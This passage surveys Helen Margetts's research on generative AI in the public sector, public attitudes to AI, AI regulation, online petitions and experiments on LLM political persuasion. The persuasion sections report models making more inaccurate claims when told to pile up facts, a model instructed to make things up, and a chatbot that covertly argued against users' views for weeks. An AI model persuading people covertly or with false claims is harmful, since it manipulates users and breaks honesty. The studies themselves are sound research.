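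By March 2025, 55% of UK public-sector workers surveyed had used generative AI in their jobs, according to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 3,362 workers in ten countries, including 999 in the UK. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 22%, because it includes people who had tried generative AI and stopped, and the two samples covered different occupations. However, people in education, who are among the heaviest users, made up a smaller share of the later UK sample, which would tend to hide growth. A large rise is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain.

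Staff had mostly taken up the tools on their own. In the UK, 36% of respondents said their organisation had adopted AI, compared with only 19% in the EU countries. Public servants used generative AI mainly to write emails, reports and other documents, and least for dealing directly with the public. Adoption by individual staff is very different from the giant contracts Margetts studied in the 1990s, because an official can open ChatGPT without any procurement. It also means that staff may be putting official information into consumer products under consumer terms.

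The UK government published a framework for generative AI in January 2024, but only 8% of UK respondents had heard of it. Even that figure may be too high, because 9% of American respondents and nearly 30% of South African respondents also claimed to know the framework. This suggests that some people tick the names of documents they have never seen.

Around 80% of users in the later survey said generative AI had made them more productive, much the same as in 2023. These are users' impressions, and the respondents were probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues because they were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Official statistics can't yet confirm or refute the impressions. Esnaashari and colleagues cite figures showing that UK public service productivity grew by only 0.2% a year between 1997 and 2019, through two decades of digital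 programmes. It rose 1.4% in 2023 but was still about 4% below its pre-pandemic level. Most public servants had not yet tried generative AI by then, so the 2023 figure is too early to show much effect from it.

Nearly a third of users across all the countries said AI had increased what their employers expected of them. The share was more than half in South Africa, where use was highest, and under 20% in the UK. If managers respond to faster work by asking for more of it, the public may benefit without NHS staff getting the day a week they hoped for.

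### Public attitudes and the risk of inequity

The best survey evidence covers the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, has run two national surveys with the Turing. Margetts co-authored a presentation of both with Modhvadia, Sippy and others. The surveys used randomly recruited panels and included telephone interviews for people who don't use the internet, so they represent the public far better than the surveys of public servants represent public servants.

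*How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. The researchers asked about specific uses of AI, 17 in all, because few people can say what "AI" means in general. The second wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), surveyed 3,513 people across the UK about eight uses in late 2024. This time the researchers recruited extra people with low incomes or few digital skills, and extra Black and Asian respondents, then weighted the results to match the population.

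Respondents could call the same use both beneficial and concerning. In the second wave their answers varied widely from one use to another:

| Use of AI | See it as beneficial | Are concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

Most respondents (86%) also saw a benefit in cancer detection, but 64% worried that professionals would rely on the technology over their own judgement. The averages don't show differences between groups. For example, 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about police facial recognition.

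Concern about AI in welfare rose from 44% to 59% between the two survey waves. But only 18% of people had heard of this use before the survey, so most were responding to a short description of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that the two samples differ, so comparisons between them suggest trends but don't prove them.

The same caution applies to the best-known finding, on regulation. In the first wave, 62% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and in the second, 72% did. NatCen, the research organisation that supplied the second sample, reports that this view is widespread across political orientations, which Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) discuss in a separate report. The answers show a broad wish for protection, but not which law people want or what they would give up to get it. Some other answers are more specific. In the second wave, 65%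 said that a procedure for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable.

People on lower incomes were more likely to think the concerns about a technology outweighed its benefits, even after controlling for other characteristics. People with few digital skills were slightly less willing to use large language models for any of the tasks in the survey. Of the people who would not use one to help with a job application, 27% lacked basic digital skills, compared with 16% of those who had used one or were open to it.

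Margetts drew on this pattern when she warned Pearson that "the risk of inequity is always there, wherever you've got AI". She said that people with good skills and connections, and the money for the best models, will tend to see AI as an opportunity, while those on low incomes or with poor digital access are more likely to see every use of it negatively. She expected AI to take over parts of jobs more often than whole jobs, but thought lower-paid workers were less likely to get training for other work.

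The surveys support her description but do not establish its cause. One possible explanation is poor access. The 2007 audit found a similar divide in internet use, with half of adults earning under £10,400 a year never having been online. Another is that people on low incomes deal more often with the benefits system and have more to lose from a wrong decision. Training and cheaper connections would help with poor access, but someone who fears losing a benefit by mistake needs a better system and a quick way to appeal.

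In 2024, when Labour had just come to power, Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright addressed both productivity and equity in *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that data science and AI could succeed where 25 years of digital government had fallen short, and offered the new government a roadmap for reviving public services without major increases in spending. Productivity and equity can conflict. The cheapest cases to automate are simple ones involving people already comfortable online, while those who most need help tend to have complicated cases and want to talk to a person. A government could spend the savings from the first group on the second, but it would have to decide to do so. It would also need money at the start, since it would have to pay for expertise and better data before they produced any savings.

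### Regulators and a shared pool of expertise

The public wants AI to be regulated, and in 2022 the government's Office for AI commissioned the Turing programme to find out whether regulators could do it. For *Common regulatory capacity for AI*, Aitken, Leslie and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. A working group convened by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, advised the study. Margetts is the fifth of six authors.

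Regulators have to oversee the AI that firms and public bodies use, and they can also use AI in their own work. According to the Alan Turing Institute's summary, the interviews revealed significant gaps in their readiness for both, among individual staff, within organisations and across the regulatory system. Many regulators were at an early stage, lacked knowledge and skills, found it hard to recruit and keep specialists, and did not coordinate enough with each other.

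Aitken and colleagues proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. Its staff would track how regulated firms use AI, look for risks and gaps between regulators' remits, build shared tools and train people. Joining would be voluntary, and small regulators would have the same access as large ones. Dunleavy and Margetts make a similar case for pooling scarce specialists across agencies.

Interviews suit this kind of question because staff know what they find difficult. Interviews are less useful for showing how serious a gap is, and regulators who might receive free expertise have a reason to say they need it. The choice of host also deserves some scepticism, because the hub was to sit in a politically independent centre of excellence in AI with links across the research community, and that description fits the Turing itself very well.

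In March 2023 the government published a white paper on AI regulation. It proposed a "proportionate and pro-innovation" framework, as quoted by Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy, describes the strategy as light-touch, because existing regulators would govern the uses of AI and government would avoid regulating the underlying technology directly.

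Critics thought this left people exposed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) identified "significant gaps" in the patchwork of laws and regulators and called for clearer rights and new institutions. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, noted that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, and the Royal Statistical Society had also criticised the paper's lack of ambition, while the Turing, which he described as close to the policy's development, was more positive. The government answered that a flexible approach would let regulators respond to unforeseen developments. That is a fair argument against writing detailed technical rules too early, but it does little to help someone whose problem falls between two regulators or who has no clear right to challenge a decision.

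By 2025 Margetts was taking a position between the UK's and the EU's approaches to regulating AI. She told Pearson that the UK leaves AI largely to its nearly 100 regulators, whereas the EU has a single AI Act. She thought "you need both", because AI spreads into every sector but has distinct effects in each. In her example, a chatbot gives someone bad legal advice, and the fault might lie with the company that offers the chatbot, the one that built it or the developer of the language model behind it. A regulator of legal services knows what good advice looks like, but may have no power over the model's developer, whose product is also used in medical and banking chatbots. She did not say which powers should be held centrally, which is what the UK and the EU disagree on.

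Britain has since done more to encourage the use of AI than to regulate it. In September 2023 the government announced an advisory service to help businesses launch AI products. In *Artificial intelligence*, the Institute for Government doubted whether the planned support for regulators would be enough. Labour then created a stronger digital centre inside the technology department, which Margetts welcomed. In March 2025, though, the UK still had no comprehensive AI law. That June Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which allows more decisions to be made without human involvement, provided that the people affected can contest them and ask for a person to intervene. These safeguards go some way towards the appeals procedure that most people wanted, but they help only those who know that a machine made the decision. Three years after the proposal for a shared hub, Margetts was still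 urging ministers to think about where to build expertise "across regulators".

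## Experiments and online data: social media, AI persuasion and democracy

For her work on democracy, Margetts wanted records of what people do, rather than what they say about themselves in surveys. She found them on petition websites, which log every signature, even on forgotten petitions. She and her colleagues combined these records with experiments, first on social media and more recently on AI.

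### Tiny acts of participation

Margetts, John and colleagues (2015) argue in *Political Turbulence* that people can now take part in politics with very little time and effort. Sharing a post or signing an online petition takes seconds, while a meeting or march takes an evening or a day, so people who would never go to a meeting may still share or sign. These tiny acts also produce social information, which tells people what others are doing, such as how many have signed a petition. People who see a high number may think the cause might succeed, so more of them join and the number rises again.

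This feedback makes a few campaigns grow very fast while most attract almost nobody. Small accidents early on can determine which ones grow, so neither organisers nor governments can easily predict which will. The book concludes that social media are producing a new kind of pluralism, the model of democracy in which many groups compete for influence. Earlier pluralists imagined stable, organised groups, whereas Margetts and her co-authors see "a chaotic, turbulent form of politics".

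Margetts discussed the consequences in a talk reported in MIT Media Lab's *How do Social media Shape Collective Action?* Social movements used to form a shared identity and then act, she said, but people now act first and identify with each other afterwards, which makes lasting change harder to achieve. It is still possible, as when the Indignados protests in Spain led to Podemos, a party that won a substantial share of the vote, and when Jeremy Corbyn became Labour leader after a campaign that spread on social media.

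### Thousands of petitions, few successes

The best evidence for the book's claims about success and failure comes from two British government websites. *Petition Growth and Success Rates* (Hale, Margetts and Yasseri, 2013) tracked 8,326 petitions on the Downing Street site between February 2009 and March 2011. The government promised a reply to any petition with 500 signatures. Only 534 petitions (6%) got that many, and 230 of those did so on the day they opened.

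A replacement site opened in August 2011, and this time the team recorded the signatures every hour. In *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013) analysed 19,789 petitions with a total of 7.3 million signatures. Half the petitions had a single signature. Only 0.7% reached the 10,000 needed for an official response, and 0.1% reached the 100,000 needed to qualify for a debate in Parliament. Petitions that had 100,000 signatures after three months had collected an average of 3,000 in their first ten hours.

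To describe this pattern, the team assumed that existing signatures bring in new ones:

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))

Here N(t) is the number of signatures after t hours, μ is the appeal of the particular petition, and r(t) is an "outreach factor" that is the same for every petition on the site and shrinks as petitions age. For example, a petition with 100 signatures and a μ of 0.5 gains 50 signatures in the next hour if r is 1, but almost none if r is 0.001. The team estimated that r fell to 0.1% within ten hours.

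Many theories of collective action predict an S-shaped curve, in which support builds slowly until it reaches a critical mass and then grows rapidly. The successful petitions had no slow phase, even in the hourly data. Yasseri and colleagues suggest that this is because of how people find petitions. About half the visitors came from Facebook or Twitter, where people rarely go back to look for a post they missed.

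A strong first day predicts success, but this does not show that early signatures cause later ones. An issue with many existing supporters would attract many signatures on the first day and afterwards, even if nobody looked at the total. The records also contain no information about who signed or why.

### Experiments on social information

An experiment can separate a cause's popularity from the effect of seeing that it is popular. For *Social information and political participation on the internet* (2011), Margetts, John and colleagues asked 668 people whether they would sign six petitions on international issues such as climate change and whaling. A control group of 173 saw no signature numbers, while the other 495 saw how many people had signed. Each person in this second group saw two petitions with more than a million signatures, two with a medium number and two with fewer than 100.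 The numbers came from real petitions on the same issues.

The control group agreed to sign 61.5% of the petitions. People who saw more than a million signatures agreed to sign 66.7%, a statistically significant difference of about five percentage points. Low and medium numbers had no significant effect. The researchers took this as support for a tipping point at around a million, but they tested no numbers between 575,000 and a million, so the experiment doesn't show exactly where the threshold lies.

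The result also does not fit easily with the petition data, since most successful petitions took off with a few thousand signatures, a level at which the experiment showed no clear effect. Yasseri and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. Signing is so easy that many people are willing to do it, and the organiser's main problem is reaching them in time. Social information may therefore matter most when it determines which petitions people see.

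In March 2012 the government site's homepage began to list the six petitions with the most signatures in the previous hour, which made it possible to test this. Hale, John and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data*, found that the list did not increase the total number of signatures, which averaged 9,500 a day in the three months before and 9,300 in the three months after. But signatures became more concentrated on the most popular petitions. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every petition has the same number and approaches 1 when one petition has them all, rose from 0.82 to 0.85.

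The rise is small, but only about a fifth of active visits passed through the homepage, and the team calculated that the list could have raised the coefficient by 0.04 at most. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, something else may have changed in the same months. Still, the simplest reading is that the list moved attention from some causes to others without making people more active. Hale and colleagues inferred that some visitors were "aimless petitioners", who wanted to sign something but had not decided what.

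Petitions can affect policy. One against road pricing gathered 1.8 million signatures in 2007, and officials privately admitted that it had helped to stop the plan. But signing a petition is about the easiest political act. The data show that online campaigns are volatile. The book's larger claim that they make politics as a whole unstable depends more on examples such as the Arab Spring.

### Blame, abuse and deepfakes

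In 2025 Pearson asked Margetts whether social media were an easy scapegoat. She said they had become what we blame "rather than people or failing institutions", and worried that people then feel nothing can be done. Pearson had mentioned the television drama *Adolescence*. Margetts admired the programme but not the commentary, which blamed social media and ignored the out-of-control school and the slightly violent father. Her mother, a social worker, used to say that when a child is injured, society looks for somebody to blame, and "that's what a social worker is for".

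She made a similar complaint about politicians who blame algorithms. Her comment is an opinion about a television drama, though, and does not show that social media is blameless. In the MIT talk she called technology "definitely a factor" in the new movements and said social media might also contribute to mistrust of institutions.

The Turing programme studied online harms. In a 2019 review, Vidgen, Margetts and Harris estimated that 30–40% of people in the UK had seen online abuse and that 10–20% had received it. In 2024 Sippy, Enock, Bright and Margetts surveyed 1,403 UK adults about deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio of people faked with AI. About 15% said they had seen harmful ones, such as pornography or scams, while 90% were concerned about the spread of deepfakes and 8% had used tools to make them. The gap between concern and experience may be smaller than it looks,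 because people cannot report deepfakes they mistook for real.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Margetts's recent experiments, led by Kobi Hackenburg, test whether AI can change people's political opinions. They all measure persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion, in percentage points, between a control group and people exposed to a persuasive message or conversation.

The first, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), found that messages GPT-4 had tailored to each reader moved opinion by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. When two critics warned against treating this as final, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) and said they expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

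They then worked with others to compare 24 models. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of research on language models, larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the gains soon diminished.

The next study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), was far larger and used conversations. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults, who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Margetts was the eighth of ten authors. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after chatting with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

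Personalisation helped, as Hackenburg and Margetts had expected, but only by 0.43 points on average. None of the methods, including training a model on people's attitudes and demographic details, added more than one point. Model size mattered more. The researchers estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be 1.59 points more persuasive.

Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text, could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.50 points. The researchers also built a tool that scored at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group without much money or computing power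 could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, and safeguards on the largest commercial models would not stop it.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

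The drawback was lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's were when it used the facts-and-evidence strategy, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Models that produce as many facts as possible may just get more of them wrong.

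The effects faded, but not completely. A month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

### AI against expert persuaders

The earlier work had not shown whether a chatbot was more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people. Several of the authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which funded the research. Margetts is the seventh of eight authors, and the paper credits her only with helping to revise the manuscript.

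Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped to choose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
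|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The team then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. After this coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

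The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points when the researchers held the AI to human speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that the AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply, not a better understanding of people. The chat system may have exaggerated that advantage by stopping debaters from pasting in prepared text, something a real campaigner could do.

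In the last experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give some or all of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Their sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction is harder to maintain in a fast conversation with dozens of claims that nobody has time to check.

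### From paid conversations to elections

These experiments show what AI can do once somebody has agreed to talk to it. The participants were paid volunteers from an online survey site who chatted by text with a stranger. In the 2026 policy experiments, they typically spent 14 minutes on a subject they might never have raised themselves. People who would never sign up for such a study may be harder to persuade, and human persuaders may do better in person or with people who already trust them. The researchers measured opinions and small donations, not votes, so neither study can show that AI has changed an election.

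The effects also fade. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed policies, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

The most direct test of everyday use comes from researchers outside Margetts's group. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which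 moved opinion by 21 points.

The two results are compatible with Hackenburg's. AI can be very persuasive when people discuss politics with it, but a chatbot cannot make its users do so. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their experiment covered only one policy, and the covert chatbot might have had more chances to persuade people on a topic that came up more often. Even a one-point shift could matter in a close election if a popular chatbot pushed all its users the same way. But the chatbot in this experiment argued against each person's existing view, so the result does not show a one-point gain for one side.

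Margetts made her clearest statement on AI and elections in 2024, when more than four billion people were due to vote. Hackenburg and Margetts wrote that personalisation with the models of the time seemed unlikely to make static political messages dramatically more persuasive. Later results support them on personalisation, but their own later work found conversations much more effective than static messages.

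Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (November 2026) that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. That is a fair challenge to the more alarming predictions, although a covert campaign would try to leave no evidence. Open campaigns are easier to study, and CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that some were already using AI to exchange texts with voters before the 2026 US midterms, sometimes to persuade them. If a campaign left a random group of voters off its texting list and surveyed everyone after the election, researchers could start to measure whether the texts had changed how people said they voted.
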